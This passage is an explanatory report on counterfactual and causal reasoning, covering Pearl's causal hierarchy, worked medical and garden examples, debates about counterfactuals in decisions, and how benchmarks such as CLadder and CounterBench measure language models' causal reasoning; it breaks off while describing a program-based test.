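# Counterfactual reasoning in language models: how it is measured and why it matters for planning and decision support

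## What is a counterfactual question, and what does answering one take?

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular observed case if something about it had been different. Would the patient have recovered without the drug? Would the firm have kept its customers if it had held its price? Courts ask such questions to settle liability, doctors ask them when a treatment goes badly, and philosophers and psychologists have studied them for decades. They are difficult to answer because nobody can observe the alternative outcome, such as what would have happened to the patient who took the drug if they hadn't taken it.

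People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, counterfactual questions as well as for advice about what to do next. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), gives the example of a model that helps with a diagnosis. The model has to identify what is causing the patient's condition and anticipate what different treatments would do. The usual way of distinguishing these two tasks comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

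### Three kinds of question

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into three levels, each with its own notation:

- Association, P(y | x): how probable is Y = y in cases where X = x? A customer who buys toothpaste is likelier to buy floss too.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how probable is Y = y if someone sets X to x? A shop wants to know what will happen to sales if it doubles the price.
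- Counterfactual, P(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′): how probable is it that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′? Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary; what would Joe earn with a degree?

Sales records alone are not enough to answer the price question, because much else may also have differed when the price was high. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) separates interventional from counterfactual questions by time, with interventional questions typically about the future and counterfactual ones about the past. Time is a decent guide, but it matters more that a counterfactual question comes with a known outcome, which a good answer has to use.

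To give these expressions exact values, Pearl uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each observed variable from its causes and from hidden circumstances. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by four components: the hidden variables U, which are determined by factors outside the model; the observed variables V; a function vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ) for each observed variable; and a probability distribution P(U) over the hidden variables. Here paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes among the observed variables, and uᵢ for the hidden variables that affect it. In a medical case, U might cover a patient's physiology and history. Once U has a value, the equations determine every observed variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from P(U). Drawing an arrow from each cause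 to each of its direct effects gives the causal graph, which shows which variables depend on which but not the form of the functions.

The notation do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations and P(U) unchanged. Whatever used to influence X no longer does. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is the sum of the dice and Y is the difference between them. Someone who sees that the sum is 2 can be certain that the difference is 0, because both dice must show 1. But under do(X = 2), a player announces a sum of 2 regardless of the roll, so the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

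### When the treated do worse on a treatment that works

The recovery rate observed among treated patients can differ substantially from the rate that would result from treating everyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same illness, half are severe cases. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, the recovery rate is 0.4 with treatment and 0.2 without. Among mild patients, it is 0.9 with treatment and 0.7 without.

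| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 | 50 | 10 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 315 |
| Total | 500 | 225 (0.45) | 500 | 325 (0.65) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both severity groups. In the bottom row, which combines the groups, treated patients recover less often than untreated patients, 0.45 against 0.65, because nine in ten treated patients were severe cases before treatment. Anyone who saw only that row would advise against the treatment. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets treated and who recovers.

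The remedy is to take the recovery rate within each group and weight it by the size of that group in the whole population:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(recovery | treat, severity) × P(severity)

This gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 for treating everyone and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 for treating no one. The numbers are the same as before with the labels swapped.

This works only if someone recorded severity and if nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. Statisticians call a causal question identifiable when the available data and assumptions are enough to answer it. Pearl points out that a graph like this one, with an arrow between every pair of its three variables, has no testable implications. If the doctors had also been more likely to treat patients with family at home to look after them, 0.65 would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from the table.

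Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mostly for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Those people tend to survive anyway, while the drug kills everyone else.

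### Abduction, action and prediction

Answering a counterfactual question takes one more step than predicting the effect of an intervention. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, divides the calculation into three steps. The extra step, abduction, comes first and involves inferring the hidden circumstances from what happened. The second, action, is to replace the equation for the variable in question with the imagined value. The third, prediction, is to solve the altered equations using the inferred circumstances.

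Suppose a student's test score follows Y = 2X + U, where X is the number of hours studied and U is the effect of everything else about the student and the day. The student studied for 3 hours and scored 10. What would the student have scored after studying for 5 hours?

1. Abduction: 10 = 2 × 3 + U, so U = 4.
2. Action: set X = 5.
3. Prediction: Y = 2 × 5 + 4 = 14.

If U averages zero across all students, the interventional answer to "what score does 5 hours of study bring?" is 10. The extra four points are specific to this student on this day, and we can infer them only from the observed score. A reasoner that skips abduction will answer 10, though some tests of language models don't require abduction.

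Most evidence does not determine U exactly, so abduction produces a revised probability distribution over the hidden circumstances. In the drug example, a person picked at random has a 25% chance of surviving with the drug, but it would have saved only about 2% of the people who went without it and died. Those people make up 48.3% of the population. Only people with natural resistance survive on the drug, and the members of this group who have it make up 1.05% of the population, which is about 2% of the group. The same procedure shows that the drug would have killed roughly nine in ten of those who went without it and lived. So the doctors in the example were prescribing rather well, which neither the survival rates nor a trial of the drug on the whole population would show.

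In ordinary language, the verb form can mark the difference between updating on evidence and rerunning a case. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences from the philosophy of conditionals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, because we hold Kennedy's death fixed and treat the killer as unknown. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" strikes most people as false. To evaluate it, we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot and rerun history from that point, so Kennedy's death is no longer a given.

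### What experiments leave open

Even a large experiment generally cannot answer counterfactual questions, and two small models show why. Let X be 1 if a patient is treated, Y be 1 if the patient recovers, and U be a fair coin flip (0 or 1). In the first model, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, Y = X XOR U, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the treatment reverses every patient's outcome.

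| Hidden coin | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | XOR, untreated | XOR, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains one recovery and one failure, so a randomised trial of any size will find a 50% recovery rate in both arms, whichever model is true. But the models have different implications for a patient who got the treatment and recovered. If Y = U, the coin must have been 1, and the patient would have recovered without treatment. If Y = X XOR U, the coin must have been 0, and the patient would have stayed ill without treatment. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the treatment caused this patient's recovery or made no difference.

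Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair of models, with a patient who took the treatment and died, and prove that the problem is typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, interventional facts do not determine all the counterfactual ones, just as associations do not determine all the interventional ones. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one. One exception is a system in which Y copies X, where experiments determine every counterfactual.

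Counterfactual questions can still be answered despite the theorem, but this requires something besides data, usually an assumption about the form of the mechanism. The study example assumed that scores are a linear function of hours, with everything else added on. If that is true, an experiment can measure the slope of 2, and the answer follows from the slope and the observed score as 10 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 14. Pearl notes that this holds for linear systems generally. The coin example has no comparable assumption that would settle its answer.

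Without such an assumption, data can still narrow the range of answers, sometimes by a lot and sometimes not at all. In the example of the 1,000 patients, 60 out of 100 severe patients fail to recover when treated, and 20 out of 100 would recover untreated. Anywhere from none to all of those 20 could be among the 60, so if a severe patient was treated and did not recover, the chance that they would have recovered without the treatment is between 0 and one third. Out of 100 mild patients, 10 fail to recover when treated and 70 would recover untreated. Anywhere from none to all of those 10 could be among the 70, so for a mild patient who was treated and did not recover, the chance is anywhere from 0 to 1, and the data do not narrow the range.

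Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a question has an answer. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that Pearl's method assumes hidden variables that would completely determine the outcome if known, and that in many cases no such variables exist. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid on that point but agrees with Pearl that a general theory is possible. When a model lists every real cause and some chance remains, Beckers treats the outcomes under different actions as independent. On this view, if the coin represents pure chance rather than a real property of the patient, the treated patient who recovered would have had an even chance of recovering without treatment. Applying this view requires knowing that the list of causes is complete, which Beckers thinks is feasible mainly for things people have built, such as manufacturing processes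 and computer programs, including AI systems.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which aims to give the mathematics of counterfactuals an axiomatic basis, acknowledges that nobody can validate a counterfactual in the real world without making assumptions. This limits how researchers can test language models. They can calculate the correct answer for a case they invent and define with equations, but for a real patient they have no known correct answer to compare with the model's.

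### Which decisions need which answers

Much of the time this does not matter, because choosing what to do rarely requires a counterfactual answer. The standard rule tells an agent to pick the action x with the highest expected utility,

EU(x) = Σ P(Y = y | do(x)) × U(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and U(y), in this formula only, is the value of outcome y. Every probability in it is interventional. If recovery is all that counts, treating everyone scores 0.65 and treating no one 0.45, and there is no need to know what would have happened to any given patient under the other option.

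*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a lawsuit to illustrate the contrast. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Before starting the drug, a 55-year-old woman, Juanita, asks whether to take it. She can compare the risk of diabetes for people like her with and without the drug. Confounding may make those risks hard to estimate, but they are ordinary probabilities of future events. After three years on the drug she has diabetes, and she asks whether the drug caused it. She already knows that she took the drug and fell ill, so she has no event left to predict. Instead, she wants to know how the two are connected. The court, which ruled for Pfizer, made the same distinction. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that Lipitor causes diabetes at doses of 10, 20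 or 40 mg, left the question open for 80 mg, and found no proof that the drug had caused the illness in the individual test cases.

Assigning blame requires answering a counterfactual question. Pearl observes that civil courts hold a defendant responsible if the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's action. But a bad result does not necessarily mean the decision was bad. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a doctor who gives a drug because its expected effect is positive. That was the right choice given the information available, whatever a later calculation shows about that patient.

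Learning from a single case also requires counterfactual answers. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a robot arm whose push fails to separate two blocks. The robot's world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action, infers the blocks' mass and friction from the way they moved. It then works out which push would have separated them, and the robot starts its next attempt from that push. This answer is useful because the blocks' mass and friction will be the same next time. If a random slip had caused the failure, the counterfactual answer would still be valid but much less useful.

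Harm is contested, but on the usual understanding, a treatment harms someone who would have been better off without it (a later section gives the formal definition). Counting the people harmed therefore depends on each person's outcomes with and without treatment, and nobody can observe both. Yang and colleagues show that data on the results of each action determine the average benefit of switching from one action to another, but not how often the switch does harm. Among the 1,000 patients, for example, treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, which could mean that it helps 20% of patients and harms nobody, or that it helps 35% and harms 15%.

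Researchers disagree about whether decisions should depend on counterfactuals. Pearl and Scott Mueller have called counterfactual analysis vital for good decisions, while Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) gives a reason for concern: when the outcome is death, the policy that counterfactual reasoning selects will in general let more people die. Suppose that patients with the illness above die if they don't recover, and that the treatment saves 35 patients in 100 and kills 15. A rule that gives each death the treatment causes three times the weight of each death it prevents will score the harm at 45 and the benefit at 35, and so withhold the treatment. As a result, 55 patients in 100 will die, compared with 35 if all were treated.

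Mueller and Pearl also gave an example in which they argued that only counterfactual analysis would detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that their counterfactual analysis used data from outside the experiment, while their interventional analysis did not. It proves that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm when they use the same information and Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions. This removes most of the case for counterfactuals as a better way to make decisions. The rest of the case depends on values, because someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one needs to know about individual harm, and has to accept both the extra deaths and the extra assumptions.

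### Four uses of one word

Researchers who study language models use "counterfactual" in several senses. Only one refers to the kind of question described so far, which concerns an observed case with hidden circumstances and takes three steps to answer.

In a looser sense, a counterfactual question is any question with a premise contrary to fact. If Mount Everest were a thousand metres lower, which mountain would be the highest? Answering (it would be K2) means suspending one fact and keeping the others, but there is no noisy outcome from which to infer anything hidden. IfQA, a test set built mainly on Wikipedia knowledge, asks questions of this kind. CRASS, another test set, typically states a single event and asks what would have happened without it. This wording is closer to the formal sense, but the cases are very simple, and Zhao and colleagues caution that high scores on them do not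 show an ability to handle long or complicated ones. In their survey, they also distinguish "What if I do...?" from "What if I had done...?", which matches Pearl's division between intervention and counterfactual. But they use "intervention" to mean an action introduced into a described situation, not a change to the process that generates data.

Other researchers use "counterfactual" for a familiar task with altered rules, such as addition in base nine or chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. These tasks test whether a model has learned a general procedure or only the common version of the task. They don't involve an actual event or the question of what would have happened otherwise.

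Finally, researchers can edit a model's input and see whether its output changes. For example, they might change a few words in a film review so that praise becomes complaint, or change the applicant's sex in a loan application. These edits help explain the model's decisions, or serve as extra training examples that teach it which words should matter. The counterfactual here is about the model's own behaviour, so it is unusually easy to check. Anyone who has the program can run it again on the edited text with the same random draws and see what it would have done, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment.

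## What do formal tests of causal reasoning measure?

To get causal questions with a reliable answer key, researchers usually write a small structural causal model, calculate the answer from it and put the question into words. The text then contains all the rules and numbers a language model needs, so outside knowledge shouldn't help. The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its name refers to the ladder of causation, Pearl's three levels of causal questions.

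### How CLadder builds a question

CLadder is a program that generates new questions on demand. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists CLadder's parts: a causal graph whose variables take only two values, a query about that graph, a "causal engine" that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and the query into English. The queries come in ten types across the three levels, and every answer is yes or no.

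Here is an invented question in this format. Fertiliser affects soil quality and whether roses bloom, and soil quality also affects whether roses bloom. Roses bloom on 40% of plots without fertiliser and on 65% of plots with it. Will fertilising a plot increase the chance that its roses bloom? A generator like CLadder would produce the question and its answer as follows:

1. Choose a graph, here fertiliser → soil quality → bloom, with a second arrow straight from fertiliser to bloom.
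2. Choose a query, here the average treatment effect, P(bloom | do(fertilise)) − P(bloom | do(don't fertilise)).
3. Calculate. No arrow points to fertiliser, so there is no confounder and the observed rates equal the interventional ones. The effect is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25.
4. Check the wording. The effect is positive and the question says "increase", so the answer is yes. If the template had said "decrease", the answer would be no.

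Other queries take more work. One concerns only the part of the effect that runs through soil quality, and another concerns how the fertilised plots would have done without fertiliser. Deterministic counterfactual questions use fixed rules instead of probabilities. For example, an alarm rings if the door or the window opens. The door opened and the window stayed shut. Would the alarm have rung if the door had stayed shut too?

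In the original CLadder results, OpenAI's text-davinci models scored slightly above the 50% expected from guessing (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026). Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". They also proposed a prompt called CausalCoT, which has the model extract the graph, classify the query, collect the numbers and write the problem formally before solving it. When Clarke and colleagues tested two models from 2023 on newly generated questions, GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and GPT-4 scored 71.0%. Scores have since passed 90%, and many researchers have cited CLadder results as evidence that language models can reason about causes.

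### CounterBench and invented names

CLadder's stories are often about familiar things, so a model may be able to guess from general knowledge. Chen, Singh and colleagues, in *CounterBench*, a test presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, replaced the familiar things with made-up words such as "Ziklo" and asked only counterfactual questions. These contain no probabilities. A typical one lists a chain of events in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur "if not X instead of X". The 1,200 questions come in five types:

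- Basic questions change one event.
- Joint questions change two events at once.
- Nested questions make one assumption and then add a second on top of it.
- Conditional questions change one event after stating that another was observed.
- Backdoor questions change an event that shares a cause with something further down the chain.

Each question involves between five and nine events. Half the answers are yes and half are no, both overall and within each type, so a model that guesses will get about 50%. Chen and colleagues tested ten models, including these six:

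| Model | Plain question | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

All ten are older models. With a plain question, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did clearly better than guessing. In Chen and colleagues' results, CausalCoT improved seven of the ten models by 3 to 24 points, although they write that it brought most models little or no improvement. In 86% of the errors that remained with CausalCoT, the model identified the causal relationships correctly but worked out the wrong value for Y. In another 12%, it misread the relationships, and in 2% it found the right value but gave an answer that contradicted it.

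The paper's own prompting method, CoIn, targets the 86%. The model first extracts the graph and the stated facts. It then goes through abduction, action and prediction, computing events one at a time, each only after the values of its causes are known. Finally, it checks every value against the rules. CoIn raised four of the six models in the table to about 90%. On the counterfactual questions in CLadder, two Gemini 1.5 models averaged 79.0% with CoIn, compared with 64.8% with CausalCoT and 64.2% with a plain question.

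### An audit of CLadder

Clarke and colleagues investigated what a high CLadder score shows about a model. They generated 9,866 new questions, so no model could have memorised the answers, and gave them to language models and to a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest's inputs were surface features of the text, such as the number of characters, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. They did not include the graph. After training on CLadder questions, the random forest got 86.8% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol got 84.4%, or 93.5% with reasoning switched on, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers.

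| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |

The random forest did this well because CLadder's answers follow patterns. In questions about average treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities and checking for "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer correctly, even when the text supplies seven probabilities. Collider-bias questions are even more predictable, because the answer to "does X affect Y" is always no. They describe two causes of the same event, neither of which affects the other, and report a correlation between them that appears only because someone selected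 cases by that event.

Language models can pick up these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on published CLadder questions. The models had probably not seen CLadder before, and they initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The smallest model improved about as fast as one ten times its size, which the researchers take as a sign that all four were learning something superficial.

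The researchers then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the answer is not identifiable without them. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

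Deleting a single word sometimes had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time when "hard-working" was changed to "working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several words raised that to almost 100%.

On CounterBench, the researchers' final test, OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6-sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score high on CLadder because they saw CLadder data in training and learned its patterns.

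### When comparing two probabilities is correct

The most effective of these shortcuts, comparing two probabilities, is often valid causal reasoning. In the rose question, nothing influences where the fertiliser goes, so the comparison is exactly what a statistician would do. Turn one arrow round, so that soil quality affects which plots the gardener fertilises, and the same comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose that half the plots have good soil, and that the gardener fertilises 90% of those and 10% of the poor ones. Roses bloom at these rates:

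| | Fertilised | Not fertilised |
|---|---|---|
| Good soil | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Poor soil | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| All plots, as observed | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| All plots, if the gardener treated them alike | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The observed rates are still 65% and 40%, but fertiliser now lowers the chance of blooming by 15 points on either kind of soil. The correct answer has changed from yes to no, which can be worked out only from the graph and the rates for each soil. As with the severely ill patients in the previous section, the shortcut fails when a confounder is strong enough to reverse the difference. With a weaker confounder, the shortcut would get the size of the effect wrong but still answer a yes/no question correctly.

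Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, call a question "causally naive" if a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy gives the exact answer. To find such questions about interventions, they delete every arrow that leaves the treatment and check whether anything still connects the treatment to the outcome. If nothing does, observing the treatment and setting it give the same answer. A counterfactual question can also be naive, for instance when all the evidence concerns events before the treatment, because that evidence describes the case but not how it turned out. Without any filter, 57.9% of the questions they generated about interventions and counterfactuals were naive.

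If the comparison is right for most questions, a model that uses the graph perfectly when it has one and assumes no confounding when it doesn't will lose very little accuracy when the graph is deleted. A model may also be able to guess the missing arrows from the familiar nouns in CLadder's stories. The small drop in the deletion experiments therefore shows that CLadder seldom requires the graph, but not whether the models use it.

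It is also not very surprising that models score above chance without the probabilities. Collider-bias questions don't depend on any numbers, and some other questions never included probabilities. In one of CLadder's standard settings, the effects in all 37 of its realistic stories run in a consistent direction, so anyone who recognised the story could often guess the answer. A model that must answer yes or no will use whatever text remains, so its answers are little evidence of how it responds to the complete question.

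### Did the models learn the generator's patterns?

No one outside the companies that make commercial models can check whether their training data included CLadder questions. It plausibly did, because people have copied the published questions into many public repositories. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. But several of their results fit poorly with the idea that the models score well because they learned the patterns in CLadder's questions.

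Collider-bias questions should be the easiest for a model that has learned the patterns, because the wording alone gives the answer. The random forest got all of them right. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 got 94.5%, GPT-5.6-sol got 69.7% and GPT-5.2 got 58.6%. On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, where the simple comparison also works nearly every time, all three GPT models scored about 88%, compared with 99.0% for the random forest.

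The random forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactual questions, however, so the surface features it used can't explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 94.0% and 93.4% with reasoning on. These questions are also the closest to the subject of this report. They are fairly simple, since a model only has to change one value and follow a few rules, but the models do seem to be following the rules.

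Reasoning also helps most on questions that require calculation. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 74.9% to 99.1% on "marginal" questions, which require a weighted average of probabilities, and from 94.2% to 99.6% on average treatment effects, where a comparison is enough. A model that only recognised the question's form would benefit less from the extra working. The single-word deletions used marginal questions, and the results are labelled "GPT-5.2", which elsewhere in the audit means the model with reasoning off. They may therefore mainly show how unstable a model is when it has to do arithmetic without writing anything down.

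Clarke and colleagues chose open models that had probably not seen CLadder. Two of them, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 55.3% and 63.9% before any extra training, but 74.2% and 78.0% when Dai and colleagues ran CLadder. The two teams used different samples of questions, which may account for part of the gap. If these models had not seen CLadder, then a model can score in the high seventies without prior exposure to it.

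Even so, CLadder is a poor measure of causal reasoning. A classifier that never sees the graph outscores GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning off, so a high total score is weak evidence that a model is doing anything more sophisticated than the classifier. Some of the questions are also faulty. Dai and colleagues checked 50 by hand and found 8 that were ambiguous, lacked necessary information or had the wrong answer. If that rate held across the benchmark, a perfect reasoner that had to guess on the faulty questions would score about 92%, so differences between models above that level may mean very little.

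### Why one model can score 50% and 84% on CounterBench

The audit's CounterBench results are the hardest to accept as a measure of ability, because other researchers have got much higher scores from the same models. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave CounterBench to six frontier models as a comparison for their own test in *The Illusion of What If*, and the models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. In the table below, the first two columns come from the audit. The last column gives the results from Chen and colleagues for GPT-4o, Dai and colleagues for the OLMo models, and Wang and colleagues for GPT-5.5.

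| Model | Audit, reasoning off | Audit, reasoning on | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | – | 52.8% plain, 89.4% with CoIn |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.4% | – | 58.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 50.4% | – | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% |

Clarke and colleagues' prompt required a one-word answer, so a model with reasoning off had to trace a chain of up to nine events without writing down any steps, which is hard. But this can't fully explain the scores near 50%, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol also stayed near 50% with reasoning on, and both do very well on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which require the same kind of thinking.

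The word "causes" may be part of the trouble. A farmer who says that drought causes crops to fail doesn't mean that crops fail only in droughts. Asked whether the crops would have failed in a wet year, the farmer might say "not necessarily". CounterBench does not accept that answer. Its questions have a definite answer only if the causes in the text are the only ones, so that V1 occurs exactly when X does. On that reading, the answer is no to the chain question above and to the joint, nested and conditional questions that Chen and colleagues print as examples, since each removes an event that Y depends on. If the events might have other causes, the text doesn't settle any of the four questions. Dai and colleagues likewise rate CounterBench as ambiguous, although they consider the information in its questions sufficient.

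Newer models may be especially likely to avoid a definite answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which models could label a counterfactual claim valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" for 92 of 100 claims and correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid ones, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. When the answer must be a one-word yes or no, a model that would otherwise answer "it depends" has to choose one. If it gives the same answer every time, it will score exactly 50%, because half the correct answers are yes. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and two other models gave a single answer to every question in four of the five types. They also counted unclear replies as wrong, which could help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 39.8%, well below chance.

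It is unknown whether the frontier models in the audit did the same, but counting how often each one said yes would largely settle it. Ambiguity would also help explain why CoIn works so well. The prompt tells the model to treat each "causes" as an equation and recompute every event from its listed causes. This organises the calculation and also removes the doubt about other causes. Some of the gain that Chen and colleagues attribute to better inference may therefore come from telling the model how to read the question.

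The near-chance scores also weaken the audit's own explanation. Clarke and colleagues tested their four open models on CounterBench too. After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, the models' scores rose from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol had learned CLadder's patterns in the same way, we would expect them to score above chance on CounterBench as well. The researchers acknowledge that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the same features.

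High scores on CounterBench also call for caution. Its questions contain no probabilities, so the random forest's 79.1% must come from the length of the text and the presence of certain words. The same classifier did no better than chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which suggests that CounterBench has strong surface patterns of its own. Two of the six frontier models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 79.1%, and none beat it by more than 7 points. CounterBench was supposed to require more than pattern recognition, but these scores don't establish that the models went beyond it. A separate objection is that its questions don't require abduction.

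### Right answers that graders miss

A yes/no test gives credit for a correct guess, even if the reasoning is bad. Tests that ask for a formula can instead mark a correct answer wrong, because many of them compare the model's output with a reference answer as text, and the same quantity can be written in different forms. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program called DoVerifier, which takes a causal graph and the model's expression and searches for a derivation using the rules of probability and do-calculus, Pearl's rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). On synthetic data and existing causal tests, DoVerifier recovered correct answers that text matching had marked wrong.

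A checker needs the causal graph to judge whether a model's expression is correct. Suppose the reference answer is P(bloom | do(fertilise)) and a model writes P(bloom | fertilise). In the first garden, where nothing influences which plants get fertiliser, the two are equal and the model is right. In the second, the gardener favours good soil, so they differ and the model is wrong. A correct expression there would be the bloom rate of fertilised plants in each kind of soil, weighted by how common that soil is, even though this looks nothing like the reference answer. A checker like DoVerifier can distinguish these cases, but it assesses only the expression, so a model could pass and still get the arithmetic wrong.

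### Causal parrots

Researchers also disagree more broadly about what a correct causal answer from a language model can show. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models cannot be causal, even when they answer causal questions correctly. They explain that people write down what they know about causes, and models learn from that text. If thousands of documents state that a higher altitude means lower temperatures, a model can learn that these words go together. This is only an association between words, but it matches a causal fact about the world, so the model can repeat it when asked how the temperature would change if a town were higher up. Zečević and colleagues formalise this with what they call a meta structural causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about another structural causal model. They conjecture that whenever a language model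 succeeds at causal inference, its training text contained such facts. In their experiments, the models of the time were poor even at reciting these facts.

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues interpreted high scores more favourably in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, also from 2023. They argued that the causal knowledge a model supplies is valuable wherever it comes from. Statistical methods usually depend on an expert to draw the causal graph, and a model trained on a great deal of expert writing can help. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model that only repeats what it has read could still propose useful graphs. They differ most over mechanisms that nobody has written about, where a model would have to work out the consequences itself.

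CLadder's variants come closer to this case than everyday causal questions do. Clarke and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, the question sets that Jin and colleagues originally published. It scored 94.1% on the set with nonsense words and 95.2% on the set where the causes contradict common sense, about the same as on the other sets. Reciting facts about the world can't produce those scores, because the first set has no relevant facts and in the second they are misleading. A defender of the parrot hypothesis would have to say that the model is reciting something else, such as regularities in CLadder itself. The audit makes this claim, but the claim doesn't easily explain the collider and CounterBench results.

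### Building a harder test

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping future question generators private, so that no model can train on their output. If that isn't practical, they want researchers to report how well a simple classifier does after training on the public questions. They also consider building a generator realistic enough that its questions contain only real-world patterns, but they doubt this is possible without data from real systems.

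A private generator would still produce naive questions, which have valid shortcuts, so it also helps to control how many a test includes. Dai and colleagues rejected enough of them to reduce the proportion of naive questions from 57.9% to 37.9%. Most of the questions in their test ask for a number, so guessing works much less often than on a yes/no test. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 29.3% of the naive questions correctly but 17.1% of the others.

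## Which step of the reasoning fails, and can training repair it?

A model can answer most of the test questions described so far without abduction, because the text states everything it needs. The test in *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires abduction because it hides one input to a short computer program. To say what the program would have returned for a different visible input, a model first has to work out the hidden input from what the program did return.

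### The same program with and without a hidden value

Each question shows a function in the programming language Python, with a known input x and a hidden whole number r. The model sees the result of one run and has to say what the result could have been for another x, with everything else unchanged. One of the functions picks r at random between 2 and 8 and follows these rules:

- If x is greater than 15 and r is less than 5, return x + r.
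- If x is greater than 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, return r − x.

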